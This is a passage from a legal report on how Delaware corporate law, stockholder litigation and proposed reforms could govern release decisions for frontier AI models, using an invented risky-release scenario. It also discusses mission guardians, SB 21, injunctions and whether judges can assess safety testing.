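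The chapter suggests paying employees in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. It also suggests paying them in cash, raised by selling bonds that the company does not have to repay if it keeps to its mission. It acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that some dangers would appear years after an employee had collected the shares, and that few investors would buy the bonds. It concludes that citizens who take the risks seriously should not rely on companies' private arrangements.

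The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about why the board lost. Some employees may have been loyal to Altman or angry that the board explained so little. The episode is also weak evidence about ordinary release decisions. Delaying a model for a few weeks harms employees much less than losing their chief executive, which may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, define mission guardians as people who can override investors to protect a company's mission and who answer only to themselves. They agree that guardians may do too little but argue that they may also do too much. Because guardians have neither investors to hold them accountable nor pay that rewards success, they can harm investors and the mission at the same time.

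Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement caused no public conflict for about two decades. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes.

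Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly destroyed the company, lost most of its members and may have made the company less safe, because prominent safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. They think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the danger of another such crisis. Anthropic's investors have better protection because a large majority of stockholders can end the trust, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They accept that this power also makes the trustees less able to protect the public. The founders' new share may matter here because, if it carries a vote on ending the trust, the required majority cannot be reached without the founders.

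Fried and Reiter recognize that two failures are weak evidence, and they do not claim to know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society overall. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Both episodes fit the opposite diagnosis at least as well. The guardians lost because Unilever in one case, and employees and Microsoft in the other, had the power to defeat them. Fried and Reiter also accept that a loss to investors is not in itself a failure. In the example, a guardian who blocked the early release would cost stockholders an expected $1.5 billion and save society an expected $8 billion.

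That saving depends on what competitors do. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies will achieve little, because other companies will take the profitable opportunities those companies give up. If a rival with no guardians released an equally dangerous model the following week, stopping the first release would have prevented very little of the expected harm.

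## How a case reaches court and what the court can order

Suppose again that criminals have used the model from the hypothetical release to attack a chain of hospitals. A stockholder who wants the directors or the chief executive to repay the company for the resulting settlements must first find out what happened inside the company, then persuade a judge that the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue. Many suits end at one of these steps, before anyone testifies. A stockholder who wanted to stop the release beforehand would face most of the same obstacles and have only days to overcome them.

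### Who can sue

Only stockholders can bring a derivative suit, and section 327 of the Delaware Code requires them to have owned shares at the time of the decision they challenge. Someone who buys a share after the hospital attack therefore cannot sue over the release. If Anthropic lists its shares as planned, its new investors cannot sue over earlier releases either. Suits over a public benefit corporation's mission also require a minimum stake.

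At private developers, the stockholders are mainly founders, investment funds and employees. A fund can afford to sue, but it would be suing the managers of its own investment and might lose its place in the next funding round. Employees often know the most about safety problems, but those who hold only stock options do not own shares yet. Some startups also ask employees who receive stock to waive their right to inspect company records.

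The sale of a company can end a stockholder's case. Sidley describes a stockholder who demanded records before a merger but sued for them only after it closed. The merger had cancelled the stockholder's shares, which ended the right to sue.

The court also needs jurisdiction over each defendant. Directors of Delaware corporations accept it by taking the job, as do holders of senior posts listed by statute, such as chief executive and chief financial officer. In August 2026 Vice Chancellor Laster held that the Court of Chancery had no jurisdiction over a chief strategy officer in Utah because the officer's work did not overlap enough with any listed post (Sidley, 2026). A chief scientist or head of safety in San Francisco might avoid a Delaware suit for the same reason.

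### Getting the documents

Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets stockholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. They need a "credible basis" for their suspicion, which is a low bar. In March 2026, in a case about the sale of the media company Paramount, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled 3–2 that judges may, in exceptional circumstances, consider evidence that emerges after the stockholder's demand (Rosenello and Brown, *Hindsight Is 20/20*, 2026). All five justices agreed that a judge can rely on news articles from a reputable outlet. This should help stockholders in AI developers, since much of what outsiders know about safety disputes at these companies comes from the press.

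In March 2025 the legislature passed SB 21, which sharply limited the records stockholders can get under section 220. Stockholders had often used that section to get emails and text messages. The Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) defines "books and records" as a list of mostly formal documents, including the charter, annual financial statements, board minutes and the materials directors receive for their decisions. To get anything else, a stockholder must usually show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is necessary and essential. The table shows how this applies to the invented release.

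| Record | Whether a stockholder can inspect it |
|---|---|
| Minutes of the 40-minute call | Yes |
| The 12 slides | Yes, because management gave them to the directors for the vote |
| Written advice from the outside expert | Yes, if the directors received it for the vote |
| The full test results | Only under the stricter test, unless the directors received them for the vote |
| The head of safety's emails to the chief executive | Only under the stricter test |

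In the version where the board never hears the objection, the emails are the best evidence, but the stockholder would have to prove they were essential without having read them. The minutes and slides don't mention the head of safety's request, so the stockholder might not know the emails exist. The stockholder would most likely learn of them through a leak to a newspaper. In June 2026 a Chancery magistrate, a junior judicial officer, ordered Paramount to produce informal board materials because a New York Times article contradicted the company's minutes. That case fell under the old statute, and Rosenello and Brown think the result might be different under the new one.

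A larger gap may arise when the chief executive approves a release alone, as OpenAI's framework allows. The statute covers materials that directors receive "in connection with actions taken by the board". If management briefs the directors on a launch without asking them to act, the company could argue that the statute does not cover the briefing materials, though it is unclear whether a court would agree. However, a board cannot escape inspection by failing to keep minutes, because the court can then order the company to produce their functional equivalent.

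Private companies also have to produce records, but a stockholder may not get much. In *Mendoza v. Distributed Creation*, another case that Sidley describes, a stockholder questioned a private company's acquisition and established two proper purposes for seeking records. The court ordered the company to produce little more than a current table of share ownership and a few board-level documents.

A company can also insist that any complaint based on its records incorporate them in full, so that the judge can read a whole document instead of the sentence the stockholder chose to quote. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) predicts that this will help companies defeat oversight claims, which often concern whether the board had a monitoring system. A similar practice helped Boeing's directors in the door-plug case. Their lawyers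 filed more than 100 exhibits, and Zurn used them to check the complaint's account of what the board had seen.

Stockholders cannot normally fill the gaps through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must give the other its relevant documents. Investors suing Boeing in a federal court in Virginia had already received millions of pages, and the Delaware stockholders asked for copies. Speers and Wu, in *Chancery Court Bars Discovery to Support Demand Futility*, report that Zurn refused in June 2025. When the stockholders said that copying the files would be no real burden, Zurn replied, "That a rule is easy to break does not justify breaking it". The law presumes that the board can manage the company's claims, and a stockholder must overcome that presumption before getting the tools of a full lawsuit. But the ruling also kept documents that other investors' lawyers already had from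 the judge who decided whether the case could go on.

### Demand futility

Before suing on the company's behalf, a stockholder must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. The business judgment rule protects an independent board's refusal, so asking usually ends the matter, and nearly every stockholder argues futility instead.

The test comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers* decision of 2021, usually called *Zuckerberg*. The judge asks three questions about each person on the board when the suit begins:

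- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability for it?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any question is yes for at least half of the directors, the stockholder can proceed without asking the board.

The case concerned an abandoned plan to issue nonvoting Facebook stock, which would have let Mark Zuckerberg give away shares without losing control. Facebook had nine directors. The company conceded that Zuckerberg and two others could not judge the claim impartially, so the stockholder had to disqualify two more. The stockholder alleged that Peter Thiel was Zuckerberg's close friend and mentor, and that Zuckerberg had kept him on the board through several scandals. The stockholder also alleged that Reed Hastings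 ran a company, Netflix, that bought advertising from Facebook, and that both Thiel and Hastings believed founders should control their companies. The court found these allegations insufficient because a director can sincerely believe that founder control is good for stockholders, and a business relationship matters only if it is important enough to affect the director's judgment.

Boards of AI developers also include friends, early investors and business partners of the founders. Under *Zuckerberg*, a stockholder would need specific facts showing that a director could not risk displeasing the chief executive.

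The decision also held that a claim for carelessness does not make demand futile if the company's charter exculpates the directors, since they have no damages to fear. This hinders the stockholder in the invented case even if the target is the chief executive, whom the charter does not protect from a derivative suit for gross negligence as an officer. If the board has seven members, including the chief executive, the stockholder must disqualify at least four. The chief executive probably counts as one, but the other six face no damages for their careless vote. Unless at least three of them depend on the chief executive, the board can decide not to bring the claim. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that an impartial board might decline to pursue even a claim that was likely to succeed, because the suit would not be worth the company's time and money. Directors racing a rival developer could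 easily give that reason for not suing their chief executive.

SB 21 has made this stage harder for stockholders of listed companies. The law creates a strong presumption in favor of directors who meet the stock exchange's independence tests. According to Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened*, Vice Chancellor Will held in *Ayers v. Foley* (June 2026) that this presumption also applies to demand futility. A stockholder had challenged a $50 million stock award to William Foley, the chairman of a title insurance company. Several directors had served on the boards of Foley's other companies and invested with him in a professional hockey team. Will found these ties insufficient and dismissed the claim over the award. Alphabet and Meta can rely on the same presumption, but private developers cannot.

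Stockholders sometimes get past this stage. In the Regions Bank case, a stockholder sued to recover $191 million that illegal overdraft practices had cost the bank. The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) recounted that the Court of Chancery excused demand because most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability for ignoring red flags. The invented case would need a similar allegation, such as that the directors knowingly released a model in breach of California law, as they do in one variant.

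### SB 21's safe harbors

SB 21's safe harbors cover a company's dealings with its directors, officers and controlling stockholders. Approval by either disinterested directors or disinterested stockholders is usually enough, but a controlling stockholder who takes a company private needs both. In *New Day, New Rules*, Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello (2026) welcome the safe harbors as a way to make litigation more predictable and less common. They are corporate lawyers whose clients benefit from the safe harbors, but they are surely right that there will be fewer suits.

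Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder of Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 after Clearway agreed to a $117 million asset purchase with its controlling stockholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. Rutledge argued that the legislature could neither take away the Court of Chancery's power to grant equitable relief nor cancel existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports. The law therefore covers past transactions, except those already in litigation by February 17, 2025. Nobody had challenged the new limits on section 220. The legislature did not change either set of rules in its next round of amendments, which Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) summarizes.

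An ordinary model release needs no safe harbor, but one could matter if a controlling founder gained something that other stockholders did not. Suppose the founder also owned a robotics company that received the new model three months before other customers. Two disinterested directors could approve the arrangement, and a stockholder would then have to show that the directors had acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. Ervine (2026) reports that a court recently dismissed fiduciary claims against a public benefit corporation's directors and suggested that a safe harbor would have defeated the claims even at an ordinary corporation.

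SB 21 still lets a court block an act that violates the company's charter or an agreement with a governmental authority. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general might count as such an agreement.

### Damages and settlements

Because damages in a derivative suit go to the company, the hospitals and their patients receive nothing, and the stockholder gains only if the shares rise in value. The stockholder's lawyers usually take their fee from what the company recovers, so they have good reason to pick cases with a large loss and defendants who can pay. They have little reason to sue over a reckless release that did no damage.

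A settlement can change how a company is run. In its settlement after the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed to reform its board and create an internal safety organization that reports to the chief engineer and the board's Aerospace Safety Committee. At an AI developer, stockholders could ask for a rule requiring the head of safety to speak directly to the directors before any release near a capability threshold. A judge would be unlikely to design such a rule after a trial but could approve one that both sides had accepted. However, these reforms arrive late. The court approved Boeing's settlement in March 2022, three years after the second crash, and a frontier developer would have released several generations of models in that time.

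### Who pays

Directors rarely pay for these cases themselves. Section 145 of the Delaware Code allows a company to cover their legal costs in a derivative suit, usually as the case goes along. A company can even be required to advance these costs to an officer it is accusing. In August 2026 a Chancery magistrate concluded that the startup Mixedbread AI still owed such payments to a former officer on one issue, because the company continued to argue that the officer had failed to do the job of chief technology officer.

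A company cannot normally reimburse directors for damages or a settlement in a derivative suit, because it would be paying itself. Section 145 lets companies buy insurance for these losses, and insurers funded the $237.5 million that Boeing received. Policies typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a court has established it in a final ruling, which gives directors a strong reason to settle before a verdict.

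*Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, counted the cases in which outside directors (those who are not also executives) of US public companies had paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets. It found 13 between 1980 and 2005. Two of the best known followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose outside directors paid about $13 million and $25 million to settle investors' claims. Those two suits were about misleading investors under securities law, not about fiduciary duty.

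The count is old, and no comparable one is known to cover the years since. In 2023, Tesla's directors agreed to return pay worth about $735 million, but this was pay that stockholders said they should never have received. A director of an AI developer who took a normal salary and made a careless decision about a release would have little reason to expect to pay personally. An executive accused of hiding a safety warning has more reason to worry, especially if the evidence is strong enough to put the insurance coverage at risk.

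Insurance also limits what a company can recover. If a model caused $10 billion in losses, the insurance policy and the directors' personal wealth would normally cover only a small part.

### Stopping a release

A stockholder could ask the Court of Chancery for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until trial. The stockholder would have to show a reasonable probability of winning at trial, a threat of harm that money could not repair later, and greater harm from releasing the model than from delaying it.

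Irreparable harm would be easiest to prove if the developer planned to let anyone download the model, because it could not take back the copies. If customers can use the model only through the developer's servers, the company can restrict it or shut it down after the first sign of trouble. A stockholder could still argue that damages would be inadequate because no group of directors could repay the cost of a catastrophe. But judges require a real and imminent threat, and the worst outcomes are usually unlikely in any single release. A judge would find it hard to call the harm imminent in the earlier example of a $500 billion company, where the chance of disaster was 0.1%. The early release in that example was also profitable for stockholders on average, so comparing the harms to the company would favor allowing it.

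Demand futility is another obstacle. Exculpation does not prevent an injunction based on gross negligence, but under *Zuckerberg* the stockholder may have no right to bring that claim for the company, because the directors face no damages. The best case would again be that the directors knowingly broke the law, and the stockholder would need evidence of that before the launch.

The table shows how long comparable cases have taken.

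| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moran v. Unation*: getting records | Formal demand, May 2025 | Magistrate's decision, December 2025 | Nearly 8 months |
| Meta's nonvoting shares: getting to trial | Lawsuit, October 2026 | Planned trial, April 2027 | About 6 months |
| Boeing's door plug: deciding whether the case could go on | Accident, January 2024 | Dismissal, August 2026 | 31 months |
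| The invented release | Board meeting | Rival's launch | At most 10 days |

*Moran* took that long even though the company never defended the case. A company has five business days to answer a demand before the stockholder can sue for the records (Wright, 2025, *Moran v. Unation, Inc*). In the invented case, that wait alone would use up most of the ten days.

In an emergency, the Court of Chancery can move much faster, issuing a temporary restraining order within days and allowing early discovery. But the stockholder has to know about the release beforehand. Developers often announce a model on the day they launch it, and California lets them publish their safety report then too. A suit before release would be realistic only if the company had announced a date or an employee had leaked the plan. Meta agreed to hold back its new shares during the litigation, but a developer with a rival about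 to launch would be much less willing to wait.

The stockholder must also normally post security to cover the company's losses if the injunction proves to be a mistake. For a major model, a few weeks of lost sales could run to hundreds of millions of dollars. A pension fund might be able to post that much, but it would be taking a large risk to prevent a harm that might never happen.

Delaware litigation is therefore much better at responding to a bad release than at preventing one. Even a successful injunction might not last long. In *C&J Energy*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a judge who orders a company to take positive steps before trial must rely on undisputed facts. So a judge could more easily forbid the launch until the board had made an informed decision than order four more weeks of testing. The directors in the invented case could then hold a second meeting, hear from the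 head of safety, take outside advice and approve the same release again.

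## Proposals for stronger review of safety decisions

Lawsuits over a release usually come too late, so most reform proposals would change how developers make release decisions before anyone sues. Some would require a procedure by statute. Others would reward companies that follow one or ask judges to look harder at boards that don't.

### A mandatory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose amending state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and doubt that the companies' unusual structures keep safety a priority. They cite, among other evidence, the May 2024 resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI. Several colleagues who worked on safety or spoke openly about it had also left.

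The committee would consist of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body for startup investors, could publish a list of willing candidates. The committee would keep up with the risks and benefits of AI, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and hold management to the framework.

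Fan and Nguyen model their proposal on the audit committee, which oversees a listed company's accounts and handles complaints about them. The comparison is looser than they suggest. The federal regulation they cite mainly requires companies to disclose whether they have an audit committee, while the duty to have one comes largely from stock exchange rules. A company that breaks those rules can be delisted, but that penalty does not apply to private startups, and Fan and Nguyen do not propose another.

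Existing Delaware law would supply part of one:

- Directors who knew about the requirement and never set up the committee would be knowingly breaking the law, which is bad faith.
- If the committee existed but never met, a stockholder could bring a *Caremark* claim much like the one against Blue Bell's directors.
- If the committee studied the test results and approved a dangerous release anyway, the business judgment rule would probably protect its members.

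The statute would therefore require boards to set up a system but would do little about the decisions that come out of it. The system might even help directors more than stockholders, as Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee did in the door-plug case.

In the hypothetical release, the committee could still have helped if it took complaints from staff, as audit committees do, because the head of safety could have gone to it instead of the chief executive. But Fan and Nguyen describe a committee that recommends and audits, and they do not give it the power to stop a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has.

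It is also unclear which companies the rule would cover, since Alphabet and Meta are not startups. Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards already assign AI to a committee, such as the audit or governance committee, according to Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026). For these companies, the bigger change would be the requirement that every committee member be a safety expert, which would be hard to meet. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a developer and may own shares in one. Fan and Nguyen think a list of candidates would work because everyone in venture capital knows of everyone else, but that is also a reason to doubt the candidates' independence.

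### Protection in exchange for a verified process

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbor for AI safety. It resembles the safe harbors SB 21 created for deals with insiders, except that the approval would come from outside the company.

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit the developer once a year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer in tort. The developer would lose this protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body revoked its certificate.

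| | SB 21's committee rule | Ball's certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | At least two disinterested directors | A licensed body outside the company |
| What they examine | One transaction | The developer's safety and security practices, every year |
| Whose claims it limits | Stockholders' | Those of people harmed by customers' misuse |
| What defeats the protection | Bad faith or gross negligence by the committee | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence by the developer, or a revoked certificate |

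Under SB 21, directors' approval limits stockholders' rights, but stockholders elect those directors. The hospitals in the hypothetical case would have no say in who certified the developer, because the developer would choose the certifier.

Ball argues that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and that AI will likewise become a foundation for nearly everything people do. Making developers pay for every misuse would therefore make them liable for the harms of civilization in general. Ball also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order accidents happened. The comparison with telephones is weakest for a model near a capability threshold, because the developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities and may sell it after a borderline result, while a phone company makes no comparable decision about its network.

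Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. Ball responds that the commission could revoke that certifier's license, which would end the protection for every developer it had certified and so give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But if one certifier had approved three of the largest developers, the commission might hesitate to expose all three to lawsuits because of a failure at one. Ball also suggests limiting how many of a certifier's staff can come from the industry, and making them sell their shares in developers.

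The plan would keep directors' duties the same but change the risks a loyal director has reason to fear. In the earlier example of a $500 billion company, a full safe harbor would remove the stockholders' expected loss if that loss came entirely from victims' claims over misuse. Society's much larger expected loss would stay the same unless the audits made a disaster less likely.

Ball also offers a weaker version that deals with much of this problem. Full protection would stop at a set level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that level, the developer would get either no protection or only a presumption that it had been careful, which victims could rebut. This version seems better because capability thresholds exist mainly to prevent harms far above $500 million.

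Some features of the plan would put more pressure on boards. A company could lose its safe harbor because of a grossly negligent decision, even though exculpation would still protect the directors from damages. A certifier's warning that the company was breaking its standards would be an unusually clear red flag. The plan also does not protect a developer whose model escapes from an internal system and harms outsiders, so companies would remain liable for incidents like the 2026 intrusions.

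In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, leans towards making companies pay for the harm their AI causes, whether or not they were careful. The law could later add a defense for companies with reliable evidence that their AI was safer than human decision-making alone. Strine and Ball disagree partly about timing. Ball would grant protection now and let competing certifiers work out how to verify safety, while Strine would wait until sound methods exist. Strine's approach is safer for the public because there is not yet an accepted test of whether a frontier model is safe to release.

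Strine would also let victims pursue a company's owners if the company could not pay, mainly to stop businesses from using thinly funded entities to avoid liability. For a large developer, this would address the gap between the harm a disaster does to society and what stockholders can lose. It would also abandon limited liability, on which nearly all corporate investment depends. In *People and Persons* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Eric Orts suggests high standards of tort liability, perhaps with mandatory insurance and a precautionary review before any public release.

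*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that careful developers can already reduce their legal exposure by documenting how they manage risk, because voluntary standards carry legal force in tort law. If so, a formal safe harbor would most help developers that expected to lose in court.

Delaware could offer its own safe harbor against fiduciary claims. Directors would gain little from it because they already have exculpation without having to follow any safety procedure, but officers would gain more because their exculpation does not cover derivative suits. The legislature could protect an officer who gave the directors every written objection from the safety staff before a release. This is the report's own suggestion rather than a published proposal. It would have given the chief executive in the invented case a personal reason to relay the head of safety's request.

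### Closer review by judges

Courts could also ask more of boards without waiting for a legislature. In *Beyond the Corporate Culture Wars*, Gadinis (2025) proposes a standard called "social business judgment" for social issues that fundamentally affect a company's direction. A judge would ask whether the directors had set clear rules, consulted relevant experts and monitored the results, but would still defer to their choice. Gadinis points out that in the 1980s companies began using fairness opinions, in which a bank assesses the price of a deal, and that courts later built them into the law.

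Microsoft is one of Gadinis's case studies. Its employees refer sensitive uses of AI for internal review, and the hardest go to the chief executive. The company has reviewed more than 900 uses this way.

In a commentary for Fortune (2026), Gadinis applied the standard to AI developers. Developers would record the expert advice and reasons behind their safety policies, hold senior officers accountable when a model crosses a capability threshold, and report audits to an independent board committee. Officer accountability could have the most effect, since exculpation protects officers less than it protects directors. The effect on directors depends largely on whether failing to meet the standard would show anything worse than carelessness, which Gadinis leaves open.

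One of Gadinis's own examples shows a limit of reviewing the process behind a decision. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, OpenAI's systems flagged a user in June 2025 for planning gun violence. A safety team urged the company to tell the authorities, but OpenAI's leaders closed the account instead, because the case did not meet an internal threshold for a "credible and imminent" threat. The user later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and by July 2026 OpenAI faced seven lawsuits. On this account, the company had a rule and a team to raise the alarm, and its leaders made a deliberate decision. A judge who deferred to that decision might find nothing wrong, even if the threshold was a bad one.

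European law may push judges in the same direction. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that although the Act does not regulate boards directly, it unsettles the reasons for deferring to them because it creates expectations about oversight, traceable records and assessing risks in advance. This is plausible, because a judge can more easily fault a board's process if there is a written standard to compare it with. Neither this argument nor that of Helleringer and Möslein, who focus instead on whether directors use AI tools themselves, binds a Delaware court.

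### Enhanced scrutiny by statute

Horton (2021), in *The "Significant Social Policy Issue" Exception to the Business Judgment Rule*, proposes that judges apply enhanced scrutiny to any board decision that raises an issue such as climate change, human rights or indiscriminate weapons. This is the nearest published proposal for reviewing safety decisions under that standard, though it is not about AI.

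Horton argues that the usual reasons for deference are weaker in such cases. Directors understand finance, but they have no special skill in learning how a decision will affect people outside the company. Investors can also diversify against one company's losses, but not against a danger like climate change. A cyberattack that damaged hospitals and banks across the economy would be a similar danger. The diversification argument fits poorly with *McRitchie*, which held that directors owe no duties to stockholders as owners of other companies.

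Under Horton's test, the stockholder would have to show that the decision foreseeably raised a significant social issue. The directors would then have to prove that they had used a reasonable process and chosen one of several reasonable options. If they failed, the court would block the decision. Exculpation would not bar the claim, because the stockholder would seek an injunction and not damages.

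The test is easier to pass than it sounds. Horton describes how the University of Alaska Fairbanks replaced its aging coal plant with another coal plant after considering natural gas, solar, wind, hydroelectric power and a small nuclear reactor. Gas would have cost three times as much as coal, and the city gets less than four hours of sun on the shortest winter day. A breakdown at minus 60 degrees Fahrenheit could have closed the university. Horton thinks coal may have been a reasonable choice, despite its effect on the climate. A board that compared its options as thoroughly before releasing a model would probably win too.

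"Significant social policy issue" is too vague a trigger for AI, since a stockholder could say it about almost any new model. A Delaware statute could be more precise. The version below is a construction from Horton's test and *Unocal*, which asks whether directors had reasonable grounds to see a threat and whether their response was reasonable:

- The statute would apply if the margin of error around a test result reached a capability threshold, or if the company's assessors could not rule out that the model had crossed one.
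- The company would have to give the attorney general confidential notice 10 business days before the release.
- The directors would have to prove that they had reasonably investigated the model's dangers, including any objections from the safety staff.
- They would also have to prove that releasing the model with the safeguards they chose was a reasonable option.
- If they failed on either point, the court could delay the release for up to 30 days while the board corrected the problem. It could not award damages.

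This wording specifies what counts as the threat, which *Unocal* leaves unclear for a product launch. The directors would have to account for the model's dangers and could not rely on the rival's launch alone. The notice matters because outsiders usually learn of a release only when it happens. The statute would also have to let the attorney general sue and excuse stockholders from showing demand futility. Otherwise, most cases would fail before a judge reached either question.

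The statute would apply in the hypothetical case, because the test's margin of error extended past the 50% threshold. The directors who never heard the objection would probably fail the first question, and the judge could delay the release until they had spoken to the head of safety. The directors who overruled the objection would have a good chance of keeping their launch date, though they would have to explain why they did not release the model to a few customers first.

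The trigger would also give companies a reason to improve their testing. If the five-point margin is an ordinary 95% confidence interval, the company ran about 380 simulated attacks. Running four times as many would halve the margin. If the model still succeeded in 47% of them, the range would reach only 49.5%, and the statute would not apply unless the assessors still had doubts. They might well have doubts, because running more weak tests can produce a precise but misleading result.

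The company would still write its own thresholds, so it could avoid the statute by raising them. The legislature could set minimum thresholds, but it would have to keep revising them as models and tests changed. A 30-day delay also cannot force a determined board to change its mind, so it is most useful where the directors did not know something that would have mattered to them.

### Commitments that bind the board

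A developer could bind its own board, without anyone's permission, through a charter provision that forbids releasing a model that has crossed a published threshold unless the promised safeguards are in place. Directors cannot lawfully override the charter, so a judge would only have to decide whether the company had broken the rule, not how careful the board had been. Directors who knowingly broke the rule would be acting in bad faith.

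The rule would be hard to keep up to date. Changing a Delaware charter normally requires a vote of the stockholders as well as the board. Developers revise their safety frameworks often, and few would want a stockholder vote on each change. If the charter instead required the company to follow whatever framework was current, the board could weaken the framework the day before a launch.

A workable charter would probably let the board tighten the framework freely but require a waiting period and an outside body's consent before loosening it. Lawyers would then argue about which changes loosen it, especially when a company replaces an old test with a different one. Anthropic's trust already has a milder power. Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that the company must notify the trust before certain actions, though this right alone does not let the trust block them.

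Contracts can also provide some check on safety decisions. Delaware now lets companies sign agreements that give stockholders some control over the board's decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust both hold stock, so either could have a contractual veto over model releases near a capability threshold. OpenAI's agreement with California already calls for a contract of this kind.

A contract is usually weaker than a charter because a board can decide in good faith that breaking an agreement and paying damages is better for the company. A trust loses no money when a developer releases a dangerous model, so the damages might be close to zero. The agreement would need a clause allowing a court to order the company to comply.

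Fried and Reiter object that mission guardians answer to nobody if they use their power badly, and the same objection applies to any outside body with a veto. A rule tied to a test result leaves less room for such misuse than a general veto does. But both charters and contracts require the company's consent, and a developer eager to release its models quickly has little reason to give it.

The table compares who could enforce each proposal and when it would take effect.

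| Proposal | Who could enforce it | Does it need legislation? | Before or after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety committee (Fan and Nguyen) | Probably stockholders, since the proposal names nobody | Yes | The committee works before, but most lawsuits would come after |
| Certification and safe harbor (Ball) | The private certifiers and the commission that licenses them | Yes | Both: regular audits, and loss of protection after misconduct |
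| Strict liability, with a possible later defense (Strine) | People the AI harms | Probably | After |
| Social business judgment (Gadinis) | Stockholders | No, judges could adopt it | Mostly after |
| Statutory enhanced scrutiny (a construction from *Unocal* and Horton) | The attorney general and stockholders | Yes | Before |
| Charter commitment | Stockholders | No | Before, if they learn of the release in time |
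| Contractual veto | The other party to the contract | No | Before, if that party learns of the release in time |

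## Can judges assess decisions about AI safety?

Stricter review of releases would require a Delaware judge to decide whether a board had properly investigated what a model could do. Court of Chancery judges know a great deal about mergers but are not AI researchers. In a 1997 opinion that Stein quotes, the court called judges "ill-fitted" to decide after the fact how much business risk was appropriate. The risk that criminals will misuse an unprecedented model is much harder to judge than an ordinary business risk.

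Judges also learn the outcome of a decision before they hear the evidence. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how this affects judgment in a 1995 experiment about a city's flood precautions. About three-quarters of the people who saw only the evidence available beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify spending more. Most of those who knew that a flood had followed called the city's decision not to spend more negligent. Lawsuits make the problem worse because stockholders rarely sue over releases that go well. If 1,000 boards each accept a 0.1% chance of disaster after equally careful work, on average one of them will have a disaster, and stockholders will sue that board.

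Experts disagree about how large the dangers of AI are and how to measure them. Even a judge with technical training and no hindsight would be taking a side in that dispute by ruling that a model was too dangerous to release.

Defenders of fiduciary review can reply that a judge can assess a board's process without taking a view on the science. The judge can find out whether the directors read the test results, asked questions and heard from the people who objected. This is a good reply when a board did almost nothing, but it works less well when the board followed every step and relied on a poor test.

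### A poor test with good paperwork

Suppose a developer hires an outside company to test whether its model can break into well-defended networks. The directors receive a 60-page report, discuss it for two hours and question the testers. The report gives a success rate of 10%, below the developer's 50% threshold, so the directors approve the release.

The testers gave the model only one try at each attack, but a criminal can keep trying. If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. Real tries are not fully independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the report would still badly understate the danger.

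A judge who read only the minutes would consider the board's conduct exemplary. The directors would probably deserve to win, since they relied in good faith on an expert and nobody warned them about the method. But if courts never look at what a test measured, a developer can satisfy them by buying a long report from an undemanding tester. To decide whether the directors had reason to doubt the report, a judge has to understand at least roughly why one try is not enough.

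### Two judges on leaded gasoline

Federal judges argued about this problem in the 1970s, when they began reviewing technical decisions by government agencies. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages. Companies that made lead additives sued, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule. The full court reinstated it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. EPA* (1976).

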